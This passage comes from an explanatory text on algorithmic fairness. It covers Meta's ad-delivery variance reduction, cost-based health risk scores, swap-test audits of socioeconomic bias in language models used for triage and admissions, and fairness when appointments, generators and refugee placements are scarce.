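where the action rate is the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that rises when the ad is reaching too few people like this one and falls when it is reaching too many. With a bid of $1, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.01, an ad scores 0.03 and loses to a rival at 0.035. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 raises its score to 0.036, and it wins.

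The settlement required 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views to have a gender variance of no more than 10 per cent, and 81 per cent to meet the same limit for race. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, confirmed that Meta met these targets from May to August 2024. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. The settlement's term ends on 27 June 2026, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice to the court.

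The targets are a form of group fairness, so meeting them can still leave mothers at a disadvantage. The complaint also alleged discrimination by familial status, which the variance formula does not measure. A housing ad could reach men and women in the right proportions and still rarely reach parents.

Imana and colleagues found other gaps in the terms. The targets count views rather than people, so an ad that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times counts as balanced. They also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 per cent received 78.9 per cent of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, the terms would let Meta exempt the largest ones and still meet its target for race. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this.

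### Tests of reach and cost

To test VRS from outside, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. None was for housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers tested each ad for race and gender on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs.

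VRS reduced the variance. In all 18 tests, the variance for race was above 10 per cent without VRS and below 10 per cent with it. The variance for gender had less room to fall, since it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 tests without VRS.

These results depend on an estimate of the eligible shares, which outsiders can't see. Imana and colleagues used the average delivered shares of the ads that had VRS turned on, so if those ads had similar delivered shares, they would look close to the target almost by definition. Their shares were similar even though some of the ads were likely to attract Black women and others white men, which suggests that the system was working.

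Reach and cost do not depend on that estimate. With VRS on, the ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 per cent. Measured by people reached, the price of fairness was about 1.1. Other advertisers' bids may explain some of the difference in any one pair, because the two copies of each ad had to run on separate audiences to avoid competing with each other.

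The loss did not always help the group that had been missing out. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less often when VRS was on. This is *levelling down*, as when RandomizeThenClassify with even odds cut Tom's chance of seeing the job ad and left Maya's at 0.4.

More worryingly for job ads, the system barely worked. Without VRS, the hair-product ad's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black. When the ad was labelled as housing, the figure fell to 43 to 44 per cent, close to the estimated 42 per cent share of the eligible audience. When it was labelled as employment or credit, the figure was still 55 to 60 per cent, and the variance stayed above the 10 per cent limit for housing. The test used a single ad and three audiences, so it can't show how Meta treats job ads in general. But the settlement set no targets for job ads, and Meta had no legal duty to meet the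 housing targets for them.

Imana and colleagues then compared VRS with four separate $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of tests, the split campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with VRS, at a lower cost per person. The comparison shows that VRS's extra cost is avoidable, although equal budgets do not guarantee equal views, as the employer with $20 found. Employers could not run the split campaigns themselves, because platforms do not let American advertisers target job, housing or credit ads by demographic group, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

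A lawyer for the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said in October 2026 that the Dutch human rights institute had found sex discrimination in how Meta showed job ads, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The case drew on an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had paid to run real job listings on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures.

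### Differences that people prefer

Showing people equal numbers of ads can also make some worse off without helping others. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, Alice and Bob would be equally good customers for a credit card, but only Bob is looking for daycare. Treating them equally for credit-card ads would mean showing Bob fewer of the daycare ads he wants or hiding good credit offers from Alice, without helping the other person in either case.

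*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a careers fair. Three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer. Individual fairness requires that all three have similar chances of an interview with each employer, so it forbids giving each student their first choice. *Envy-freeness*, the classic alternative, requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own. But this would let a much weaker student object to a stronger one's interview.

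Their own rule, *preference-informed individual fairness*, lies between the two. Write π(i) for the chances of each outcome that person i receives. For every other person j, there must be some alternative set of chances q such that

D(q, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as q.

D measures how much two sets of chances differ, and d is the task metric. i may be treated differently from j as long as i likes the result at least as much as some treatment that would have been individually fair. All three students can then have their first choice, and the weaker student has no valid complaint. Any system that is individually fair or envy-free also meets this condition.

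If only job qualifications count in comparing Maya and Tom, the distance between them is 0, and the only individually fair alternative for Maya is exactly what Tom gets. Her chance of seeing the job ad is 0.32 lower than his, and her chance of seeing the household ad is 0.4 higher. This difference is fair to her if she values a household ad at least 80 per cent as much as a job ad, but not if she values it less, because she would then be better off with Tom's chances.

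Kim and colleagues showed that a computer can efficiently find the best policy under this rule for a wide range of preferences, and that people can be far better off than under individual fairness. But it is hard to learn what people want. A high bid for Maya shows only that a company expects to profit from her attention, and even her clicks on furniture ads don't show that she would give up a job ad for one. Chawla and colleagues would let people name the categories they care about, and guarantee that nobody else sees more ads from those categories than they do. Imana and colleagues suggest a simpler control that would let users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads.

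### Differing prices as ordinary business

The household-goods advertiser bid more often for Maya because she was more likely to buy. Dwork and Ilvento call bidding by expected return "actuarial fairness" and note that it is the industry's practice. They think it is debatable whether companies should pay more for women's attention than for men's, but accept that some targeting is justified, such as showing ads for maternity clothes mainly to women.

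One could extend this to defend the whole auction. Attention costs more when more companies want it, and an employer who wants to reach women can pay the going rate, just as it would pay more for a billboard on a busy street. Nozick's view that people may choose whom they serve, and on what grounds, would also support letting a platform sell each slot to the highest bidder.

But an employer on these platforms often can't choose to pay more to reach women, because of the ban on demographic targeting. Meta's automatic bidding also doesn't report what it cost to reach each user, so the employer may not know that women were more expensive to reach.

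The argument also justifies showing the household ad better than it justifies not showing the job ad. If the page had two slots, Maya and Tom would each see the job ad with probability 0.8. The gap between them comes from a shortage of slots, much as the gap between the ten students came from a shortage of aid.

If prices may differ but access to job ads should not, someone has to pay the difference. Under VRS the advertiser pays it, so an employer with a fixed budget reaches fewer people. Imana and colleagues suggest either requiring that the system never reduce an ad's total views or changing how the auction sets prices so that the platform shares the cost.

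## Medical decisions when a patient's spending or income is known

Money can affect a medical decision without anyone intending it, unlike in an ad auction, where advertisers bid openly. Williams held that the proper ground for medical care is ill health, but a hospital that uses past spending on patients' care to judge how ill they are will favour those who found it easier to get care.

### Predicted cost as a stand-in for illness

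Many American health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to identify patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product with data from a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

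The score predicted patients' medical costs, which depend on access to care as well as illness. Using cost seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more, insurance claims record costs well, and the programme was partly meant to save money. But suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for a patient who can easily get to a clinic and $1,500 for one who can't. A patient with four conditions and easy access then costs $8,000, while one with five conditions and poor access costs $7,500, so a ranking by cost puts the healthier patient first.

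Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Because the score predicted cost, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and their blood pressure and blood sugar were also worse. In a simulation, sicker Black patients below the threshold replaced healthier white patients above it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

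The study compared patients by race, not income, so it can't show how much of the gap came from poverty. Every patient had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poor people still struggle to use it if they lack transport, child care or time off work. They also think race affects care directly, through doctors' perceptions and patients' distrust. Whatever the causes, the score underestimated the needs of patients who had gone without care they needed.

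An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The disparity appears only if the auditor compares how ill the patients are. Similarly, whether a college's admissions seem fair depends on which attributes count as qualifications.

### Emergency cases with a different patient description

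Language models can respond more directly to a patient's finances, because patients and medical notes often mention jobs, housing or insurance. A *swap test* measures this response by giving a model the same case several times and changing only how the patient is described.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. The differences appeared in all nine models and remained after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, according to *AI health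 literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

Newer audits have found that poverty can also make a model recommend more care. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three inexpensive commercial models that companies are likely to build into triage tools. The patient in the test case has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. These can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent attention regardless of income.

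Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room 23 per cent of the time if the patient mentioned living in one of the city's nicer postcodes, and 73 per cent of the time if the patient was uninsured or lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 63 per cent of the time for a patient with private insurance from a job in finance, and 100 per cent of the time for an uninsured one. GPT-5.4-mini's rates ranged from 87 to 100 per cent, which Wong counts as a weaker effect in the same direction. That seems too generous, because the range is a difference of only four answers out of the 30 Wong collected for each description. The lowest rate was also for a patient who works two jobs and has no insurance, which goes against that direction.

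Gemini rated the danger at about 8 out of 10 for every patient, so the description changed where it sent people without changing how ill it rated them. Wong suggests the models associate poverty with trouble getting a follow-up appointment, which makes the emergency room the safer choice. This would fit Omar's results, since a model could send poor patients to hospital more readily and still order fewer scans for them there.

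*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The models rated the urgency of 352 cases from a children's emergency department on a five-level scale. The researchers then added one line to each record, such as the family's insurance status or housing, and had the models rate the cases again. They dropped one model from the comparison because it gave the same answer in all five trial runs for fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

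Adding a line about insurance, neighbourhood or housing to a patient's record changed 17 per cent of the ratings from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 57 per cent of those from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Models built for medicine were not reliably more stable. But these figures compare records with and without the added line, so they partly measure how easily any extra text changes a model's ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, "commercially insured" changed 19.9 per cent of ratings and "uninsured" changed 19.6 per cent.

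The direction of the changes is more informative:

| Line added (Qwen2.5-7B) | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |

As in Wong's test, signs of comfort made a patient's case seem less urgent. Housing had a much larger effect than insurance. In other studies, the pattern depends on the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that income and insurance were among the main sources of bias, and that one of the models suggested transferring uninsured patients more often. Uninsured patients in American hospitals are also transferred more often, according to research that Wong cites.

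### College places and hospital grants

Models can favour poorer people outside medicine too. For *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 fictional college applicants whose grades, test scores and family circumstances were correlated roughly as they are in real life. Four small open models admitted or rejected them at 60 American colleges. One model, Llama 3.1, rejected almost everyone until the researchers asked it to explain its decisions. The other three favoured applicants who qualified for an application fee waiver. These applicants' odds of admission were 1.9 to 5.9 times those of applicants in the same fifth for academic performance who did not qualify.

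Applicants whose parents had not been to college also had an advantage. ZIP codes had much less influence than fee waivers, and slightly favoured applicants from richer areas. When given the acceptance rates of the most selective colleges, the model Gemma 2 admitted 27 per cent of academically strong applicants from the poorest fifth, more than four times the rate for equally strong applicants from the richest fifth. At real Ivy-Plus colleges, Chetty and colleagues found that the children of the richest 1 per cent had the advantage instead.

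Whether this is unfair depends on how the college defines merit. Admissions officers often give more credit for good grades earned in difficult circumstances, so a fee waiver can help them judge what an applicant achieved. Nghiem and colleagues accept that support for poorer applicants fits this practice, but object that the models also marked down strong applicants because they hadn't faced hardship.

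Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 choices between two patients who needed the same scarce resource. The prompt stated that the two had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model had a 32 per cent chance of choosing a major donor to the hospital over an otherwise identical patient who had never donated, compared with 50 per cent if it had no preference. It had a 30.5 per cent chance of choosing a high-status professional over an hourly worker. Hospitals and colleges run by people have more often been accused of favouring donors and people of high status. The model chose unemployed patients slightly less often than hourly workers, so it did not simply prefer whoever was poorer.

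The penalty for a high-status job was largest for one of the seven resources, a financial support package from a hospital foundation. That preference is easy to defend because the patients in the prompt had equal clinical need but not necessarily equal financial need, and a fund that helps with bills should probably choose a service worker over a hedge fund manager. This reasoning does not justify the same preference for a specialist appointment.

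The size of these effects is partly due to the test format. Two patients with the same need should each have a 0.5 chance of being chosen, but the model could not declare them equal or suggest drawing lots. Any small preference could therefore decide the choice, including a preference for the patient presented first, who was chosen 76.6 per cent of the time. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the bias a real system would show. They also tested the model on a single day in October 2025, and companies have updated their models many times since.

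### What a swap test can miss

In individual fairness terms, a swap test measures the gap in chances between pairs of people at distance 0. Each case serves as its own comparison, so differences in illness cannot explain the gap, as they often can in hospital records. However, the test covers only the descriptions someone thought to swap.

The care-management algorithm would have passed a swap test on race, because race was not one of its inputs. The harm came from records that years of unequal access had shaped. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) argues that experiments that change only the name on a patient's profile can underestimate discrimination, because few parts of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. The same applies to income. A patient who had been poor for years would probably have fewer past tests and specialist visits on file, as well as different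 insurance details.

A gap between groups also doesn't show which group is worse off. The headache in Wong's test calls for urgent care, so the wealthier patients were worse off, because Gemini sent people from rich ZIP codes to the emergency room only 58 to 72 per cent of the time. If the complaint had been minor, the same gap would have meant needless hospital bills for people without insurance. Wong therefore claims only that the answers are inconsistent, not which are correct.

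A model that never adjusts its advice to what patients can afford would show no gap and pass the test, but it would serve poor patients badly. For example, telling every patient to see a specialist next week is useless to someone who can't get an appointment. If that patient is uninsured, an emergency department may be the best practical option, because American emergency departments must treat people regardless of ability to pay. Doctors make adjustments like this when they plan a patient's discharge.

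Wong takes this objection seriously but thinks it doesn't justify what Gemini did. A ZIP code describes a neighbourhood, and the patient never mentioned being unable to pay. The patient had asked a medical question and could not correct an assumption the answer didn't state. Difficulty getting appointments is also no reason to send richer patients to hospital less often when their symptoms are just as alarming.

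A patient's income is relevant to which treatment they can get, but not to how urgently they need it. If every patient could see a specialist next week for free, the reason for sending poor patients elsewhere would disappear, but their symptoms would be just as dangerous. A swap test that records only the final recommendation can't show whether income changed the assessment of urgency or only the choice of an available treatment.

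Two plans can prescribe the same inhaler while only one explains how to get help paying for it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, audited seven commercial models for such differences. They gave each model the same case of a five-year-old with asthma, varied the child's name and the family's location, and compared the plans' statements about money and access.

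### Hiding income

The simplest remedy is to remove the attribute from the data, which Kusner and Loftus call "fairness through unawareness". The software in the care-management programme was not given data on patients' race, but this did not protect Black patients. Even without any income data, its cost predictions would still have reflected who could get to a doctor.

Wong's second experiment tested how much a model can infer from a proxy. The patient gave only a ZIP code, from a rich or a poor area in each of six American cities or regions. Gemini recommended the emergency room for 75.1 per cent of patients from poor ZIP codes and 63.7 per cent from rich ones, and the poor ZIP code had the higher rate in all six pairs. Claude's answers hardly changed. GPT's rates differed by 2 points overall, but the poor ZIP code had the higher rate in only two pairs.

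So deleting the sentence about insurance would have removed most of the problem for Claude and left an 11.4-point gap for Gemini. Reading Gemini's explanations would not have revealed this gap, because none of its 2,100 answers to patients who gave a ZIP code mentioned location, income or cost. By contrast, when the models in the admissions study were asked for reasons, they mentioned parents' education in 67 per cent of their explanations and fee waivers in 44 per cent.

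A hospital could delete ZIP codes from its data, but job titles or missed appointments may reveal much the same information. Kusner and Loftus note that designers can end up choosing between discarding nearly all their data and keeping data that carries the bias. Hiding information works best when it has no legitimate use. Gandhi and Balas recommend keeping donor status and personal connections out of models that allocate care, which seems unlikely to make any medical decision worse. Removing insurance status has a bigger drawback, because someone still has to find a treatment the patient can afford.

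### Changing the prediction target

Changing what the software predicts has the most convincing evidence of the three remedies, at least for scores like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They trained three new models in the same way, on the same kind of data and without race, changing only what each model predicted. Each row of the table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted risk.

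| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. If the aim were to find expensive patients, the price of fairness would be 16.5 / 12.1, or about 1.4. But the programme exists to prevent medical crises, and the hospital could have served that purpose better, and selected patients more fairly, by predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost. The patients selected by predicted avoidable cost accounted for 21.5 per cent of all avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for those selected by predicted total cost.

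Human review was a poor substitute for selecting patients by predicted health. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The new target may make patients who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition enters the record only after diagnosis. This may be one reason to check a score against blood tests and similar measurements, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, although patients have to come in for those too.

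The nearest equivalent for a language model is to retrain it on the decision it is supposed to make. Aljohani and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 case descriptions paired with the urgency levels that nurses had assigned. Adding lines about insurance, neighbourhood or housing then changed 5 per cent of its ratings, down from 17 per cent before the training. The model still raised the urgency in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, so it had not just learned to ignore added text.

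Some of the old pattern remained, with a line about a well-off neighbourhood lowering the urgency in 5.1 per cent of cases and one about a deprived neighbourhood lowering it in 1.1 per cent. The nurses' ratings are also a questionable standard, because earlier studies found that triage levels in real emergency departments differ by insurance status and race. If such a bias came in through the way nurses describe different patients, a model could copy it and still give consistent answers in a swap test. The retrained model did well on a second set of 245 cases from a triage handbook, but its training had included 245 handbook-style cases, and any overlap between the two sets would make that result less impressive.

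### Telling the model when income may count

An instruction is the easiest remedy and keeps the information available, but it works unevenly. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that in Omar's study, prompting reduced bias in 67 per cent of cases for GPT-4o. Wong added an instruction to judge urgency independently of job, insurance and address, and to base it on the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. This eliminated Claude's 37-point gap between stated circumstances and cut Gemini's from 50 points to 17. Gemini's gap between ZIP codes fell from 11.4 points to 5.8, but it grew in one of the six pairs.

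Part of that improvement may have nothing to do with income. Telling a model to consider the worst plausible cause should make it more likely to send any patient with this headache to the emergency room, and if it sends nearly all of them, the gap can only be small. Wong's experiment did not test the two halves of the instruction separately.

Aljohani and colleagues used a more careful instruction, which listed insurance, housing, neighbourhood income and other facts that must not affect the rating unless they directly changed clinical urgency. All the shifts they measured occurred with this instruction in place. They ran no version without it, so their study can't show how much it helped, but GPT-OSS-120B still changed more than half of its ratings when they added a line about the family's circumstances.

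Both instructions cover when to ignore income, but not what to do when it matters. A hospital could separate judging urgency from choosing treatment. Staff would first give the model only the symptoms and medical history and ask how urgent the case is. They would then ask the patient directly about insurance, transport and the chance of getting an appointment, and use the answers to choose among treatments that meet that level of urgency. The patient with the headache would go to the emergency room whatever the answers were. If another patient's condition could wait a week, staff might choose between a specialist and a free clinic, and the patient would know why they chose it.

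## Fixed numbers of clinic appointments and refugee placements

A hospital that judges urgency fairly may still have too few appointments for everyone who needs one. It then has to guess who is ill, and it tends to guess better for patients with fuller records. How much the hospital knows about a patient does not affect how ill the patient is, so it is a non-qualifying attribute, like ability to pay. Agencies place refugee families as they arrive, so the date of arrival, another non-qualifying attribute, can affect a family's placement.

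### Appointments for patients with thin records

In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) studied this problem for medical appointments, programmes for gifted children and research grants, where a newly appointed researcher has a shorter record than an established one. An extreme example illustrates their results. A clinic has 100 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have an undetected illness. Detailed records let the clinic identify everyone who is ill in one group. It has no useful records for the other group, so anyone it invites from that group has a 10 per cent chance of being ill.

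A clinic that only wants to find as many ill people as possible gives all 100 appointments to the well-documented group and finds 100 ill people. An ill person in the other group then has no chance of being seen.

Equal opportunity requires ill people in both groups to have the same chance of an appointment. If the well-documented group gets a appointments, the clinic finds a of its 100 ill members. The remaining 100 − a appointments find (100 − a)/10 of the 100 ill people in the other group. So the rule requires

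a/100 = (100 − a)/1,000,

which gives a = 9.1. The clinic finds 9.1 ill people in each group, or 18.2 in total, and about 82 of its appointments go to healthy people.

Bachmat and Livni Navon compare this with three other rules:

- *Max-min fairness* looks at the number of ill people found per member of each group, and makes the lowest of these numbers as high as possible.
- *Proportional fairness* takes the logarithm of each group's number, weights it by the group's share of the population, and maximises the sum. Here that means maximising log a + log (100 − a), which is largest at a = 50.
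- *Achievable equal opportunity*, their own proposal, compares the number found in each group with the number the clinic could have found by giving that group every appointment. Those achievable numbers are 100 and 10, so the rule requires a/100 = ((100 − a)/10)/10, and again a = 50.

| Rule | Appointments for the well-documented group | Ill people found there | Ill people found in the other group | Total found | Price of fairness |
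|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most ill people | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity or max-min fairness | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 5.5 |
| Proportional fairness or achievable equal opportunity | 50 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.8 |

Equal opportunity and max-min fairness lead to the same allocation here because illness is equally common in both groups. Bachmat and Livni Navon proved that this holds more generally under some technical conditions. The example doesn't meet one of these conditions, because 100 appointments are enough to reach every ill person in the well-documented group, but calculating the allocations directly shows that they are still the same. If illness were more common in one group, equal opportunity would require finding more ill people per member in that group, while max-min fairness would still mean trying to find the same number per member in both.

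Proportional fairness is a compromise between finding many people and finding them evenly. Its score is the logarithm of the total found minus a penalty that grows as each group's share of the people found moves away from its share of the population. If each group gets 50 appointments, the score is log 55 − 0.55, or 3.45. Equal opportunity has no penalty but scores only log 18.2, or 2.90. If the clinic finds nobody in one group, the penalty is infinite.

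### Why some prices have a ceiling

Suppose each group has 10,000 members but still only 100 ill people. An appointment given to someone in the poorly documented group now has a 1 per cent chance of reaching an ill person. Under equal opportunity, the clinic finds about 2 ill people in total, and the ratio of ill people found without this requirement to those found with it rises from 5.5 to about 50. With 100,000 members per group, the ratio is about 500. It has no upper limit as the groups grow, because the clinic must limit its success rate in the well-documented group to the rate it can achieve in the other.

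With two groups, a clinic that follows achievable equal opportunity can still find at least half as many ill people as it could have found without this rule. If the clinic gives each group half of the appointments and invites the people at highest risk first, it finds at least half of the ill people in each group that it would have found by giving that group every appointment. Both groups can therefore reach at least 50 per cent of their achievable number. The best possible total cannot exceed the sum of the two achievable numbers, so the total under achievable equal opportunity is at least half of the best possible total. With m groups, it is at least 1/m of the best possible total, by the same reasoning.

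Proportional fairness has the same ceiling for two groups of equal size. It chooses a split where any change that raises the number found in one group by some percentage lowers the number in the other by at least as large a percentage. Neither group can lose more than 100 per cent, so neither can gain more than 100 per cent, and the total can at most double. The ceiling is higher if the well-documented group is small. If that group makes up a tenth of the population, proportional fairness may give it only a tenth of the appointments, and the highest possible total can approach 10 times the total under proportional fairness.

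These ceilings disadvantage people with thin records. Under equal opportunity, every ill person in the example has a 9.1 per cent chance of an appointment. Under the other two rules, the chance is 50 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in the other. If illness is the outcome metric, two equally ill people are at distance 0, so a gap of 0.45 between their chances is unfair.

Bachmat and Livni Navon defend their rule by arguing that the clinic could not have found the other ill people anyway. This is reasonable for a single month's appointments but weaker over several years, because poor access to care can leave people with thin records, as it did for many patients whom the cost-based care-management software underrated. A clinic can also gather more information. Suppose a cheap blood test narrowed the poorly documented group down to 200 people, half of them ill. Under equal opportunity, the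 clinic would then find 67 ill people instead of 18, and under achievable equal opportunity, 75 instead of 55. A clinic that aimed only to find as many ill people as possible would find 100 with or without the test, so it would have no reason to pay for it.

### Costs measured on real data

Losses from fairness constraints are usually much smaller on real data. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) measured them on six datasets, including census incomes and photographs of skin conditions. They kept the number of people selected fixed and recorded the loss in *precision*, the share of selected people who belong in the target category. Averaged over capacities from 1 to 100 per cent of the population, equal opportunity lowered precision by between 0 and 1.4 percentage points. Statistical parity, which selects the same share of every group, lowered it by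 between 0.1 and 6.9 points. If precision fell by 1.4 points, a clinic with 100 appointments would find one or two fewer ill people.

The results for these datasets differ from the clinic example mostly because the models ranked people about equally well in both groups. When Goethals and colleagues added random noise to the disadvantaged group's records alone, the accuracy lost by enforcing equal opportunity rose faster than the accuracy lost by enforcing statistical parity. Adding noise to everyone's records reduced both losses, because the model was less accurate to begin with.

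The loss from fairness also depends on capacity, which the averages don't show. There is no loss when there is a place for everyone, and the averages include those cases. In four of the six datasets, the loss was largest when places were scarce. The clinic in the example can see only 5 per cent of its patients, so its loss would probably be larger than the average.

Goethals and colleagues also ask how many extra places would make up for the loss. To find 100 ill people under equal opportunity, the clinic would need 50 from each group, which would take 50 appointments in one group and 500 in the other. That is 550 appointments instead of 100, so improving the records would probably cost less.

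### Resources placed before anyone knows the need

A health service often has to station its doctors before it knows where people will fall ill. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) illustrates this problem with two villages that share two generators. A storm cuts power to two houses in village A with probability 0.4, and to three houses in village B with probability 0.7. If both generators go to B, they serve 1.4 houses on average, but no house in A ever gets one. If each village gets one, they serve only 1.1 houses on average, but a house that loses power has a 0.5 chance of getting a generator in A and a 0.33 chance in B. Sending both generators to B therefore serves about 1.3 times as many houses as the more even plan.

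Donahue and Kleinberg call a plan α-fair if the chance that a person in need receives the resource differs by at most α between groups. Requiring α-fairness can reduce the number of people served by an arbitrarily large factor when resources come in whole units, but by a factor of at most 1/α when they are divisible. The proof for divisible resources starts from the plan that serves the most people and lowers every chance above α to exactly α. The resulting plan is α-fair because all chances lie between 0 and α, and each group keeps at least a fraction α of its original chance. The planner can then hand out the leftover resources without making the plan less fair.

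Requiring exactly equal chances can again reduce the number of doses used by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose two towns share nine doses of a drug. The first needs nine doses with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, while the second needs 81 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. If all nine go to the first town, 8.1 are used on average. Equal chances require supplying the same fraction of each town's possible need, so the first town gets 0.9 doses and the second gets 8.1. On average only 1.62 doses are then used, a fifth as many.

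For some common patterns of demand, however, a fair allocation also serves the most people. This happens when the groups' demands follow stretched versions of the same curve, such as exponential distributions with different averages or Weibull distributions with the same shape. If two regions have exponential demand averaging 20 and 40 patients, and there are 60 places, giving 20 places to the first region and 40 to the second serves the most patients and gives a patient in either region a 63 per cent chance of a place. With power-law demand, where extreme surges are more common, the price of fairness can exceed 1 but stays below a fixed limit for a given number of groups.

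A health service may not know which pattern of demand it faces. In work that Donahue and Kleinberg later built on, Elzayn and colleagues estimated demand from records that show how many people received help but not how many needed it.

### Saving places for later families

A refugee resettlement agency has to place each family before it knows who will arrive next. Some agencies use placement algorithms designed to maximize expected employment. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead an agency to place two nearly identical families differently.

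In a version of their example, families of one kind have a 70 per cent chance of finding work in a capital city and a 30 per cent chance in a remote town, while families of another kind have chances of 69 and 31 per cent. Each place has 2,500 homes, and the agency expects 5,000 families over 50 weeks, about half of each kind. To decide when to use a home in the capital, the algorithm gives it a *shadow price*, which reflects what a later family could gain from it. Being placed in the capital instead of the town raises the chance of work by 40 percentage points for the first kind of family and 38 for the second. At a shadow price of 39, all families of the first kind go to the capital and all families of the second kind go to the town, even in weeks when homes in the capital are empty. The first kind then has a 70 per cent chance of work and the second kind 31 per cent, although their chances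 in either place differ by only one point.

A lottery nearly removes this gap. If one kind of family goes to the capital with probability 0.513 and the other with probability 0.487, their chances of finding work are 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. About 2,501 families find work instead of 2,525, so the price of fairness is only 1.01.

En and colleagues turn this into a general rule. The expected results of any two families in the same weekly batch may differ by at most the distance between the families divided by a number γ, so a larger γ is stricter. The rule limits differences in families' chances of finding work, not in their chances of being sent to each city, so two families with the same job prospects could still have very different chances of living in the capital.

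### When nobody knows how many people will come

A lottery like this relies on knowing roughly how many families to expect. Dwork and Ilvento proved that there is no fair way to choose exactly n people if the selector must decide on each person before seeing the next and doesn't know how many will come or anything about their order.

A method that always fills its n places must accept each of the first n people to arrive, because it decides about them before it is known whether anyone else will come. If one more person then arrives, no places remain, so that person's chance of acceptance is 0, while everyone earlier had a chance of 1. This violates individual fairness if the last person is at a distance of less than 1 from any of the others.

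Allowing the method to leave places unfilled occasionally helps very little. Suppose it must fill all n places 95 per cent of the time when exactly n people come. Each of those people then has at least a 0.95 chance of getting a place. If another person comes after them, all the places are already taken in at least 95 per cent of cases, so that person's chance is at most 0.05.

If the selector knows how many people will come, they can draw n positions in the queue at random before anyone arrives and accept whoever turns up in them. This is fair whatever order people arrive in, but it ignores how well they qualify. If the order is also random, the selector can do better by using the earlier procedure for filling a fixed cohort without its initial shuffle. A random order would make "first come, first served" fair even when the number is unknown, because everyone would be equally likely to come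 early. In practice, the order is rarely random. Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends at a company tend to hear about its job openings first.

### Guarantees for placement over time

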